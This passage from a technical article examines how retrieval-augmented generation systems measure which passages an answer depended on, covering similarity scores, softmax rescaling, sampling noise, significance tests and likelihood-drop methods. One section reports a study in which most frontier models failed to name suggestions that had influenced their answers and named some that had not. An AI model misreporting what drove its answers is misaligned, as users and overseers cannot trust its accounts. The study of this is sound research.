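One of their results is more favourable to text-change scores. They compared one original sentence with several versions that differed only in the number, and BERTScore ranked the nearest number above the farthest in 92% of cases when the changes were random. Leave-one-out also compares every new answer with one original, so BERTScore may give a usable ranking if only the number changes. But this doesn't help with the bridge example, where BERTScore would have to rank a new number against a new wording.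 The size of the error also may not matter much for a date, since 1938 and 1913 are both wrong.

Errors that RAG systems make on their own can be just as hard to detect. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) compared answers with their source documents to find unsupported statements. Embedding-based methods worked on synthetic errors with no false alarms. On three benchmarks of real errors by models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, the false positive rates were 100%, 88% and 50%, which means that every correct answer in the first benchmark was flagged. Sinha argues that this happens because plausible errors stay close to the source text. Comparing an answer with a document isn't quite the same as comparing it with another answer, but a model that guesses at a missing year after a passage is removed would make this kind of plausible error.

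### Refusals, hedges and length

In the first version of the bridge example, the model refuses to answer without passage A, and A scores 0.60. In the second version, the model guesses 1938, and A scores 0.03. The original answer depends on A equally in both versions. The scores differ because of what the model does when it lacks the year. Text-change scores therefore aren't comparable between a model that refuses and one that guesses, or between two deletions that the same model responds to differently.

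Refusals usually differ a great deal from the original answer, so they are easy to detect, but differences in their wording add some noise to the similarity scores. The three refusals in the first version all meant the same thing, yet their similarities to the original ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. RAGONITE avoids this by having the model return a fixed sentence when the evidence doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o returned that sentence for 199 of 600 test questions.

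A fixed refusal causes a different problem when it is the original answer. Deleting a passage that doesn't contain the information will usually produce the same refusal, so every passage scores zero. These scores are correct because no single passage changed the outcome. But if a system converts them into percentages that sum to 100, ten useless passages get 10% each.

A hedge changes how strongly an answer states a claim. Without passage A, the model might write "The Ostrey Bridge may have opened in 1931." The year is still there, but a user who needs the date for a legal document can no longer rely on the answer. Frias examined a deployed system that used embedding cosine to catch rewritten instructions that had changed meaning. The system missed all 56 altered instructions in the test, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine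 of 0.96. Weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", were among the worst cases. Their AUROC was 0.000 in one set of examples and 0.125 in the other, so the system nearly always ranked the weakened instruction as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite. For negation, the AUROC was about 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

Length can distort a score in the other direction. If deleting passage B leads the model to add "It carries the coast road across the estuary", the claim about the year is unchanged. But the word-overlap score is now 0.50, because only six of the new answer's twelve distinct words are in the original. BERTScore as given above would hardly change, because it is based on matches for the original's tokens and has no penalty for extra ones. Implementations often also match the new answer's tokens against the original, and then the addition lowers the score.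 Neither method suits every purpose, because an added sentence is irrelevant to someone checking the date but matters to someone checking the whole answer for unsupported claims.

### How RAGONITE turns scores into percentages

Two of RAGONITE's steps affect what the user sees. The first puts the question in front of both answers, because "It opened to traffic in 1931" means little without the question, and an answer such as "Yes" or "1931" means even less.

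The drawback is that both texts now share a long stretch of text. In RAGONITE's test set, the completed questions average 14.98 words and the human-written answers 10.39, so on average the question would make up about 59% of the text. Word overlap gives an idea of the effect. Putting "What year did the Ostrey Bridge open?" in front of each answer lowers the score for the wrong year from 0.29 to 0.18 and the score for the rewording from 0.67 to 0.23. The rewording's score falls more because the question supplies the name of the bridge, which the new answer had dropped. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.38 to 0.05, but the rewording is still wrongly scored as the larger change.

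Embeddings won't follow these figures exactly, but the shareholding experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that surrounding text makes a changed number harder to detect. Saha Roy and colleagues found that Jina embeddings worked better here than BGE or OpenAI embeddings, though they don't report a comparison with and without the question.

The second step, which turns the scores into percentages, is a softmax. If $c_i$ is the score of passage group $i$ and $t$ is a setting called the temperature, then

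$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/t}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/t}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates differences between the shares, and RAGONITE uses 0.05. Its developers introduced the temperature because the shares could otherwise look "somewhat degenerate to end users", for example when the top group of six receives 20% and the other five about 16% each.

In that example, the ratio between two shares is $e^{(c_i - c_k)/t}$. If the 20% and 16% came from a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 multiplies the exponent by 20, so the ratio becomes $1.25^{20}$, or about 87. The top group then receives about 94.5% and each of the others about 1%. The scores haven't changed, but the user sees one dominant source instead of six passages of similar importance.

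In the bridge example, scores of 0.03 and 0.12 would give shares of 48% and 52% at a temperature of 1, and a split that close to even might make the user suspicious. At a temperature of 0.05, the gap of 0.09 between the scores becomes a ratio of $e^{1.8}$, or about six to one, so passage B receives 86% of the credit for the date even though it doesn't contain it.

The same formula can be used to calculate score differences from the shares. In RAGONITE's sample explanation, the first two groups have shares of 67.32% and 15.13%, and the last has 0.28%. If the temperature was 0.05, the underlying scores of the first two groups differ by only 0.07, and those of the first and last by 0.27. The earlier examples show that a paraphrase alone can produce a gap of 0.07.

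Saha Roy and colleagues chose the temperature because, in these flat cases, it concentrated the shares on one to three pieces of evidence, about as many as an answer in their test set needs. The concentration therefore reflects what a typical answer needs, not how strongly a particular answer depended on its passages.

A softmax also discards the overall size of the scores. Scores of 0.00 and 0.09 produce the same shares as scores of 0.80 and 0.89, although in the first case neither deletion changed the answer much and in the second both changed it greatly. Showing the raw scores next to the percentages would let the user tell these cases apart. A softmax never changes the order of the scores, so any measure of how often the top passage is correct would be the same at every temperature.

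### When a rough measure is enough

Embedding similarity is defensible because it takes little compute, runs locally, and catches the large changes that matter most, such as an answer that turns into a refusal or moves to another topic. Cao's results support the last point, since the models' similarity scores rose with the human ratings from one group of sentence pairs to the next.

The defence works best for a system that refuses when it lacks information. In RAGONITE's test, the retrieved evidence came from the right page for about 61% of questions, so a model that relied only on the evidence should have refused about 39% of them. GPT-4o refused 33%. If GPT-4o behaves the same way when a passage is removed, it will seldom replace a missing year with a plausible wrong one. But GPT-4o-mini, which writes RAGONITE's new answers, may guess more often.

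A better embedding model helps only somewhat. Frias chose several fixes in advance and tested them on examples written in a separate session. Switching to a model that had done well in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. A rule that took word overlap into account scored 0.75 on the first set of examples and 0.53 on the new ones. An NLI model's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.53, with a wide margin of error. An operator who tuned any of these on their own answers could easily think they had solved the problem.

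Comparing claims is a more promising method. The operator splits the original answer into separate claims and checks which of them each new answer still makes. If the original answer is "The Ostrey Bridge is a steel bridge that opened in 1931," deleting passage B may remove the claim about steel, and deleting passage A may remove the year. A single text-change score mixes the two effects, whereas comparing claims shows which passage each claim depended on.

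There is some evidence that fact-based measures are more sensitive to errors. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into every sentence of a set of summaries by replacing a few words. BERTScore and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that takes word order into account, hardly fell, while the paper's own fact-based score dropped significantly. The researchers designed that score for this purpose and kept the edits small, so it was likely to do much better. But these edits resemble an answer changing from 1931 to 1938 while the rest of its wording stays the same.

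A language model can compare answers without an explicit list of claims. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusion of a medical review from the abstracts of its studies, then repeated the task with every factual claim in the abstracts negated. The models' conclusions followed the false evidence. Three judge models scored the conclusions against the published ones, and the average score for Gemini Flash 2.5 fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. The judges' scores correlated at up to 0.81 with those of human annotators, most of whom had about two years' experience in pharmacy or the life sciences. This shows that judge models notice reversals, but reversing all the evidence is a much larger change than altering one date, so it doesn't show that they would catch every wrong digit.

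If the user cares about one value, the operator can extract it from each answer and compare only that. The years 1931 and 1938 differ, so passage A scores 1. The reworded answer still gives 1931, so passage B scores 0. Deng and colleagues found that even embedding models generally did better once the context around a number was removed, though a plain string comparison is enough for a year. With access to the model's probabilities, the operator could also check how likely "1931" was at that point in the answer. Extracting a value requires someone to decide in advance which value is in dispute, and it doesn't work for a summary or an explanation, which has no single value to extract.

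Judges and claim checks also cost more, since every new answer needs at least one more call to a language model. Running the judge only on passages with high text-change scores would save money and still catch false alarms such as passage B, but it would skip passage A, which scored 0.03.

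## Separating the effect of removal from ordinary variation

KGRAG-Ex, the medical system that deletes parts of a knowledge graph, produces one message for users and a technical one for developers. In the newborn example, the technical message describes "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" as "a highly influential entity" because removing it led to a different answer twice. According to the same message, oligohydramnios has only a moderate impact because removing it led to a different answer once. Balanos and colleagues show three deletions for this example, with one answer for each, and the answer changed in two of them.

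These changes may mean little if the model's answers vary anyway. Suppose the model picked the other option in 30% of runs with nothing deleted (an invented figure). At least two of the three deletions would then appear to change the answer about 22% of the time, even if none had an effect. Ruling this out requires measuring how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

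At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the correct year, "1931", has a probability of 0.7 and "1938" has 0.3, about three answers in ten will give the wrong year even with every passage in place. A temperature setting controls the draw, using the same formula RAGONITE uses to turn scores into percentages. Low temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the top one, called greedy decoding.

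Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but on most commercial servers it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

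According to Thinking Machines Lab, a model's answer to the same prompt can change because other people are using the service at the same moment. The server groups requests from different users into batches, which vary in size with how busy it is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers instead blame the parallel hardware, believing that the processors add their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time.

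A forum summary of the post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 distinct answers. When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, in which one prompt ran alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer diverged at the 58th token in a batch of eight and matched in the other three batches. This check shows that batching can change an answer, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

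This variation can change test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these settings. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation, but users of a commercial model can't normally choose the precision.

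Batching may also affect explanations directly. RAGONITE can run its deletions in parallel, so the server may process the resulting answers together and the original answer under a different load.

### Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem

Even on a server that always gives identical answers to identical prompts, deleting a passage changes the prompt and so slightly changes the probabilities at every step of the answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a rounding difference turns "eggs" into "butter", after which the rest of the text can go a different way. Deleting a whole passage disturbs the calculation far more than a rounding error does.

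In the bridge example, the model might give "opened" a probability of 0.41 and "welcomed" a probability of 0.40 as the next word after "The Ostrey Bridge". Deleting passage B, which gives only background, might reverse their order. If the operator samples many answers, the mix of wordings will hardly change. But under greedy decoding, every answer switches from "opened in 1931" to "welcomed its first traffic in 1931", and passage B gets a score even though only the wording changed. Generating more answers won't help, because greedy decoding produces the same answer each time.

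Greedy decoding can also hide a real effect. If deleting passage A lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer still gives 1931, and A scores zero. Sampling would show that nearly half of the answers no longer contain the year. (Another solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it remains, which requires no new text.)

Under greedy decoding on a stable server, the deletion did cause the change in output. Khan and Bhuyan used this reasoning to attribute the whole shift in citations to the four words they had planted, which suited their purpose because they wanted to know what those words did. A ranking of passages is supposed to show the effect of losing each passage's information, but if two verbs were nearly tied, almost any edit of the same size could have changed which one the model chose.

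### The resampling baseline

To measure ordinary variation, the operator generates several new answers from the full, unaltered prompt and compares them with the original answer. The average change is the resampling baseline. If $a$ is the original answer and $a_0^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of $n$ new answers from the unaltered prompt, then

$$b = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{sim}\left(a,\, a_0^{(j)}\right), \qquad \text{excess}_i = \text{score}_i - b$$

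In the first version of the bridge example, passage A scored 0.60 and passage B scored 0.02. If new answers generated with both passages in place have an average similarity of 0.97 to the original, the baseline is 0.03. Subtracting it gives an excess of 0.57 for passage A and −0.01 for passage B, so there is no sign that deleting B affected the answer.

Both parts of the subtraction must use the same original answer, because that answer may be unusual. If the model gives 1931 in nine runs out of ten but the original answer was 1938, most new answers will differ from the original whichever passage the operator deletes. Every passage will then get a high score, but so will the unaltered prompt, so the subtraction removes the excess.

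An average isn't enough to judge a single score, because the operator also needs to know how widely the changes spread around it. Suppose the baseline is 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from one answer to the next. The retriever fetches ten passages, none of which has any effect, and the model writes one new answer for each deletion. The ten scores are then ten random draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is roughly normal, the largest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

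$$0.08 + 1.54 \times 0.05 \approx 0.16$$

Some passage will therefore top the ranking with a score twice the baseline. Subtracting 0.08 from every score doesn't change the order. If the scores have a long tail of large changes, as text-change scores may well have, the top score will tend to be slightly higher.

Rescaling makes this noise look more meaningful. If the ten scores fall at their typical distances from the mean, RAGONITE's formula with a temperature of 0.05 gives the top passage about 32% of the credit and the bottom one about 1.5%. The user sees one main source and several minor ones, although all ten passages are irrelevant.

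*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rescaling. It answers questions from a knowledge graph, then explains each answer by removing one entity or relation at a time and generating one new answer after each removal. It divides every score by the largest, so the top component always gets 1, and for evaluation it counts anything above 0.5 as important. If ten scores reflect only ordinary variation and the largest is 0.16, the cut-off before rescaling is 0.08, and about half of the ten will count as important.

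More answers per passage reduce the noise. With 25 answers from the unaltered prompt and 25 after a deletion, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{25} + \frac{0.05^2}{25}} \approx 0.014$$

With 25 answers in each condition, a true excess of 0.04 is about 2.8 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. With one answer in each condition, the standard error is 0.07 and the same excess is only 0.6 standard errors. Using 25 answers for each of ten passages and the baseline means generating 275 answers to explain one, while RAGONITE generates up to ten.

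### Testing whether a change is real

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test the null hypothesis that an edit to the prompt leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. They object to the common practice of running a model once before and once after an edit, because either answer could have come out differently by chance.

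Their procedure generates $k$ answers from the original prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, and $k$ from the edited one, $y'_1, \ldots, y'_k$. It then collects two sets of similarities, one between pairs of original answers and one between each original answer and each new one:

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$$

If the edit had no effect, the two sets should look alike. The procedure uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart their distributions are, and this distance is the effect size. To see how large a distance chance could produce, it repeatedly splits all $2k$ answers at random into two groups of $k$ and recalculates the distance. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. The procedure shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities,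 so the similarities are not independent.

An operator could apply the test to any deleted passage, because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. But it requires enough answers from each condition. With three per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.05.

Testing ten passages also creates ten chances of a false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. Reaching that threshold requires at least five answers per condition. In the worked example, 25 answers per condition give about an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.04 in a single passage without the correction, but about 50% with it. Restoring the 80% chance takes 42 answers per condition, or 462 in total.

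In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question and then added an instruction to act in a particular role. They expected medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to make little difference to the answers, and roles such as comedian and child to change them. The two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, mostly behaved this way. None of their eight tests with medical roles was significant, compared with five of the eight with other roles. The seven smaller models did not show this pattern, with significant results in 7 of 28 tests for medical roles and 6 of 28 for the others.

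None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4, though their effect sizes ranged from 0.20 to 0.25. The AI conference reviewer role had a significant effect of 0.28. Without the significance test, an effect of 0.25 would have looked nearly as important as the 0.28. Text-change scores have the same problem when a user sees them without a baseline.

The researchers found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts, and prompts with ten retrieved passages are long. The test also compares answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it can miss a changed year. With enough answers, even a very small shift in wording becomes statistically significant. A low p-value therefore shows that the edit changed the text, but the operator still has to check whether it changed the claim.

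### How four answers become a label

Zhou and colleagues avoid most of the noise from wording by comparing only the content of short answers. They present CREDIT, a method for training models to state which supplied information an answer depended on. To determine the correct statement, they generate one answer with the information in the prompt and four without it. A judge model then counts how many of the four match the answer that the information pointed to.

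If the original answer didn't adopt the information's answer, the label is "non-influential". If it did, the label depends on how many of the four answers generated without the information match it. Zero or one match makes the label "influential", three or four make it "non-influential", and two leave the case unscored. Assuming the original answer adopted the information's answer, the table shows how often each label would come up for different true match rates. The true match rate is the probability that the model gives that answer without the information.

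| True match rate without the information | Influential | Unscored | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 5/16 (31%) | 6/16 (38%) | 5/16 (31%) |
| 0.75 | 5% | 21% | 74% |

If a model gives the answer half the time without the information, that information is as likely to get one label as the other. More data would not fully solve this, because the model depends on the information to some degree, and neither label describes partial dependence.

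Such cases seem to have been uncommon in this study. Between 1% and 6% of user suggestions went unscored, depending on the model and question set. Even if all 6% came from cases with a match rate of one half, those cases would make up only 16% of the total. Zhou and colleagues also simulated drawing four new answers for each case and found that 97 to 98% of the labels stayed the same, or about 95% among answers that agreed with the suggestion.

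Whether an answer counts as a match still depends on what the judge accepts. One question was what "keep fallin' on my head" in a Burt Bacharach song, and the user suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "rain" three times and "raindrops" once. The judge counted only one of the four answers as a match, so the suggestion was labeled influential, though it arguably changed only the wording. The researchers list this label as questionable. Their annotators doubted 8 of the 100 labels they examined.

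The researchers asked eleven frontier models to name any information their answers depended on. For user suggestions, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. Nine models named only 1 to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named 71% and 55% of such suggestions, but also named 65% and 23% of those that had made no difference.

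The stability of the labels suggests that a few answers are enough when the answer is a short fact and the comparison ignores wording. It is weaker evidence that a few are enough for a text-change score on a paragraph-long summary, because the wording will vary even if every claim stays the same.

### What else a deletion changes

Deleting a passage also alters the rest of the prompt, so even a precise measurement of the change doesn't show that the missing information caused it. Deleting passage 3 of 10, for example, moves the last seven passages up. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, so the move can make another passage easier or harder to use. The score for passage 3 then includes the effect of moving the later passages.

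Balanos and colleagues found that deletions near the start of a path through their knowledge graph were more likely to change the answer. Each path starts from an entity that the system usually took from the user's question, so the earlier items were probably also more relevant. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of relevance.

Removing a long passage also takes out more text than removing a short one, so part of a passage's high score in a ranking may reflect its length. Balanos and colleagues compared three sizes of deletion on 128 examples from a set of medical exam questions. Removing a sub-path (two entities and the relation between them) had the strongest effect in 57 examples, removing a single entity in 41, and removing a relation in 30. They had expected sub-paths to have the strongest effect because they contain more.

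The same researchers also ran RAG-Ex for comparison and chose to delete five tokens at a time. Removing one or two tokens often made little difference to the output, while removing whole chunks or paragraphs sometimes had inconsistent effects, which made it harder to produce reliable explanations. They give no figures for these observations, but they are relevant to RAGONITE and similar systems, which remove whole passages.

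Deletions can also leave broken text behind, which may explain why a larger deletion in the newborn example undid the effect of a smaller one. The original path stated that pulmonary hypoplasia is a risk factor for persistent pulmonary hypertension, and that persistent pulmonary hypertension has oligohydramnios as a risk factor. Deleting the hypertension term left "is risk factor for" with nothing after it and "has risk factor" with nothing before it. Deleting only "has risk factor" left two terms with no connection between them. The larger deletion removed the whole second statement and left the first intact. The model may therefore have switched answers because of the broken statements rather than the missing medical information.

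In one XGRAG example, the model is asked what material Della's gift for Jim is made of, and it answers "Gold watch". The entity "Della" gets the highest score, ahead of "Gold Watch", and removing "Della" makes the model give a made-up answer. But this removal leaves the model with a question about someone who no longer appears in the graph, so the high score doesn't show that Della's entry contained information about the gift's material.

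Finally, deleting a passage can cause the model to refuse. A prompt may tell the model to answer only from the passages and to say so if they aren't sufficient. Removing a background passage can make the remaining evidence seem insufficient, even though the passage with the date is still there. The background passage then gets a very high score because its removal stopped the model from answering, but the ranking makes it look like the source of the date.

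### Rewording the question or a passage

An explanation should also stay the same after small changes in the question's wording. If "What year did the Ostrey Bridge open?" and "When was the Ostrey Bridge opened?" produce the same answer but different rankings, at least one ranking is a poor guide to where the answer comes from.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested how rewording questions affects the answers. They took questions from three datasets, had GPT-4o make them more formal, ambiguous or wordy, and also added typing errors. They ran the new versions through four retrievers and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models used greedy decoding, which limits the variation between runs.

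Formal rewording affected retrieval least. Typing errors in a quarter of the words generally harmed it most, although extra wording was worse for keyword-based retrievers on biomedical questions. A reworded question may retrieve different passages, which complicates any comparison of explanations. To test the ranking itself, the operator has to keep the passages fixed and reword only the question in the prompt.

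Typing errors greatly reduced the models' accuracy when they answered from memory, but accuracy mostly recovered when the prompt included the correct documents, especially if the errors were mild. A mistyped question may therefore make a model depend more on its passages. If so, a change in the passage ranking could reflect a real change in how the model used them, and the operator would be wrong to treat it as noise. Perçin and colleagues measured accuracy, not passage rankings, so their results show only that this is possible.

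XGRAG includes a test that comes closer to measuring how rankings move. One of its options replaces an entity's name with a synonym and scores the entity by how much the answer changes. Li and colleagues compared the rankings from synonyms and from removal with a reference list that ordered the components by their similarity to the answer. On average, removal put the component most similar to the answer first, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by its position) of 1.00. Synonyms scored 0.56, close to the 0.50 they would score if that component always came second. In the top half of the list, however, synonyms agreed with the reference slightly better than removal did, at 0.70 compared with 0.67.

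These figures come from one model and one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", and the reference list measures resemblance rather than dependence. Still, replacing a word with a synonym keeps the information in place, so a perfectly stable system would score every entity zero, leaving no ranking to compare. The rewording evidently changed some answers, though the study doesn't report by how much.

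### Controls for the edit itself

The resampling baseline accounts for variation in the model's output when the prompt is unchanged, but not for the side effects of changing the prompt. A better comparison would be a deletion that changes the prompt in the same way but removes only irrelevant text.

Rauba and colleagues do something similar by making two kinds of edit to patient records and asking models for treatment recommendations. Control edits, such as a different patient name, shouldn't change the recommendation, while target edits, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, should. The false positive rate is the share of control edits that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of target edits it flags. The best model depended on the false positive rate the user would accept, with Phi-3 doing best at a limit of 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

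For retrieved passages, the equivalent is a placebo removal. The operator adds a passage irrelevant to the question, such as one about herons on the estuary, and then measures the effect of deleting it. If removing the heron passage gives an average score of 0.10 and removing passage B gives 0.11, there is little reason to think B's content mattered. The operator needs more than one placebo to see how much such scores vary, and each should match the real passage in length and position.

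Choosing a placebo involves a compromise. A passage about herons is clearly irrelevant, but the model can easily ignore it, whereas a retrieved passage about the bridge may influence the wording without supplying the year. A background passage about the same bridge would be a fairer comparison, but the operator can be less sure that it is irrelevant. If it does matter, subtracting its score will hide real effects.

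The operator can instead replace the passage with neutral filler of about the same length, so the other passages stay where they are and the prompt doesn't get shorter. But a filler line such as "This passage is unavailable" could make the model more likely to refuse, and random words could disrupt its answer. The next passage from the retriever is more natural text, but it may contain the same fact as the removed one.

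The comparisons differ in what can change the answer:

| Change to the prompt | What can change the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary variation |
| Delete a placebo | Ordinary variation, a shorter prompt, shifted positions |
| Replace the passage with filler | Ordinary variation, the missing information, the filler |
| Delete the passage | Ordinary variation, the missing information, a shorter prompt, shifted positions, broken references |

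Another approach is to constrain the model's answers so that they vary less. XGRAG uses a stricter, shorter version of the answer prompt, without the instructions to use headings and list references, and with an added instruction not to vary the introductory sentence with phrases such as "According to...". It also sets the temperature to 0 and leaves out the original text chunks, so the model answers only from the graph. These changes should remove much of the meaningless variation in wording, which helps a method that generates only one answer per removal.

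Li and colleagues report that a lower temperature improved their explanation scores, but those scores measure agreement with the same similarity-based reference list. They don't report the effect of the stricter prompt separately, and that prompt also changes what the system explains. If users normally see a longer answer written from both the graph and the text chunks, an explanation of the short answer may not apply to it.

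## Scoring the probability of the original answer instead

XGRAG's stricter prompt makes new answers vary less, but an operator who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need new answers at all. A language model can score existing text as well as write new text. The operator appends the original answer to the prompt, and the model computes how probable each token was, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The operator does this once with every passage in place and once without passage $i$. If $q$ is the question, $C$ the set of passages and $a$ the original answer, the likelihood-drop score is

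$$\text{drop}_i = \log p(a \mid q, C) - \log p(a \mid q, C \setminus \{i\})$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 1.10 means the answer is a third as likely without the passage. A score of zero means removing the passage did not change the answer's probability, and a negative score means removing it made the answer more likely. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes this score as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable measure of a source's importance.

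The score doesn't use a similarity measure, which could count a reworded sentence as a bigger change than a wrong year. It also handles refusals better. If the model refuses or guesses 1938 without passage A, the original answer has become much less likely, so A gets a high score in both cases.

Random variation almost disappears because the answer stays fixed, although Liu and colleagues still saw small differences from rounding. When the probability of "1931" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but the greedy answer stays the same, the likelihood-drop score is 0.55 instead of zero. When the probability of "opened" falls from 0.41 to 0.40 and the greedy answer changes to a verb with nearly the same probability, the score is only 0.02.

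The side effects of deletion remain, and a second passage or the model's own memory can still keep "1931" probable after A is gone.

### Many small changes can outweigh one large one

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score adds up the changes at every token of the answer:

$$\text{drop}_i = \sum_{t}\left[\log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, C) - \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, C \setminus \{i\})\right]$$

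Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum gives the year no more weight than "the" or "in".

Suppose the answer about the bridge has thirteen tokens, one of which is the year. Deleting passage A lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.9 to 0.3 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, so A scores $\log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10$. Passage B doesn't contain the year, but it names the bridge and is written in a similar style, which makes each of the other twelve tokens 10% more likely. B therefore scores $12 \times \log 1.1 = 1.14$, which is higher than A's score.

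Some methods divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) does this for the largest drop from removing any one chunk. It also calculates the mean drop and the average of the two largest drops, because a claim can depend on several passages. Dividing by length lets an operator compare sentences of different lengths, but it doesn't change the order of passages for the same answer. After the division, passage A scores 0.085 and passage B scores 0.088.

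The sign of the score matters too. Suppose the retriever also returns the passage that misprints the year as 1913. That passage makes "1931" less likely, so its score is negative and it ranks at the bottom, even though the model clearly reacted to it. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) drops the sign, on the grounds that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the removed word. In a study of prior knowledge, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) instead sets negative scores to zero before turning the rest into shares. The absolute value suits someone looking for every passage that affected the answer, but the sign is needed to pick out those that favoured it.

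An operator who knows which part of the answer is in dispute can score only that part. If the score covers just "1931", A gets 1.10 and B gets zero. But the model still sees the earlier words of the answer when it scores the later ones, and those words may already contain the fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues) gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Scoring the first sentence would probably lead to the source that gives the birth year. Scoring the second might lead to no source, even though the age came indirectly from that source, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

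### Removing random halves of the context

Leave-one-out never removes two passages together, so it can't show how their effects combine. *ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random sets of sources, usually sentences, and estimates each source's contribution from the results.

The method keeps or removes each source with equal probability, so about half the text disappears each time. After each removal, or ablation, it records the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed in and 0 if it didn't. It then fits a linear model to the results:

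$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the response. Log-odds suit a linear model better than a probability does because they aren't confined between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. In one example, Llama-3-70B names Steven Wilson as the artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Text about the album gets the highest weight, 7.96, and text about his work with King Crimson gets 5.17. According to the fitted model, removing the King Crimson text would divide the odds of the response by about 176.

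The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits the data because most statements depend on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. On Natural Questions, where the articles average 103 sentences, 95% of statements had at most 6 relevant sentences, compared with at most 11 for news summaries. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources, so 32 ablations were enough for an article of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later applied the same method to single tokens.

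A typical RAG system has far fewer units to score. With ten whole passages, leave-one-out takes 11 passes through the model and ContextCite usually takes at least 32, so the reason to choose ContextCite would be that it removes several passages at once.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls:

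$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(a \mid q, C) - \log p(a \mid q, C \setminus T_k)$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those sources. A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more. Leave-one-out can't lose at $k = 1$, because it picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop. It has no such guarantee at $k = 3$ or $k = 5$.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks whether the scores also predict the effects of other removals. It takes several random ablations, adds up the scores of the sources that stayed in each time, and computes the rank correlation between those sums and the actual probabilities. In an invented example, sources A, B and C have scores of 3.0, 0.2 and 1.0:

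| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
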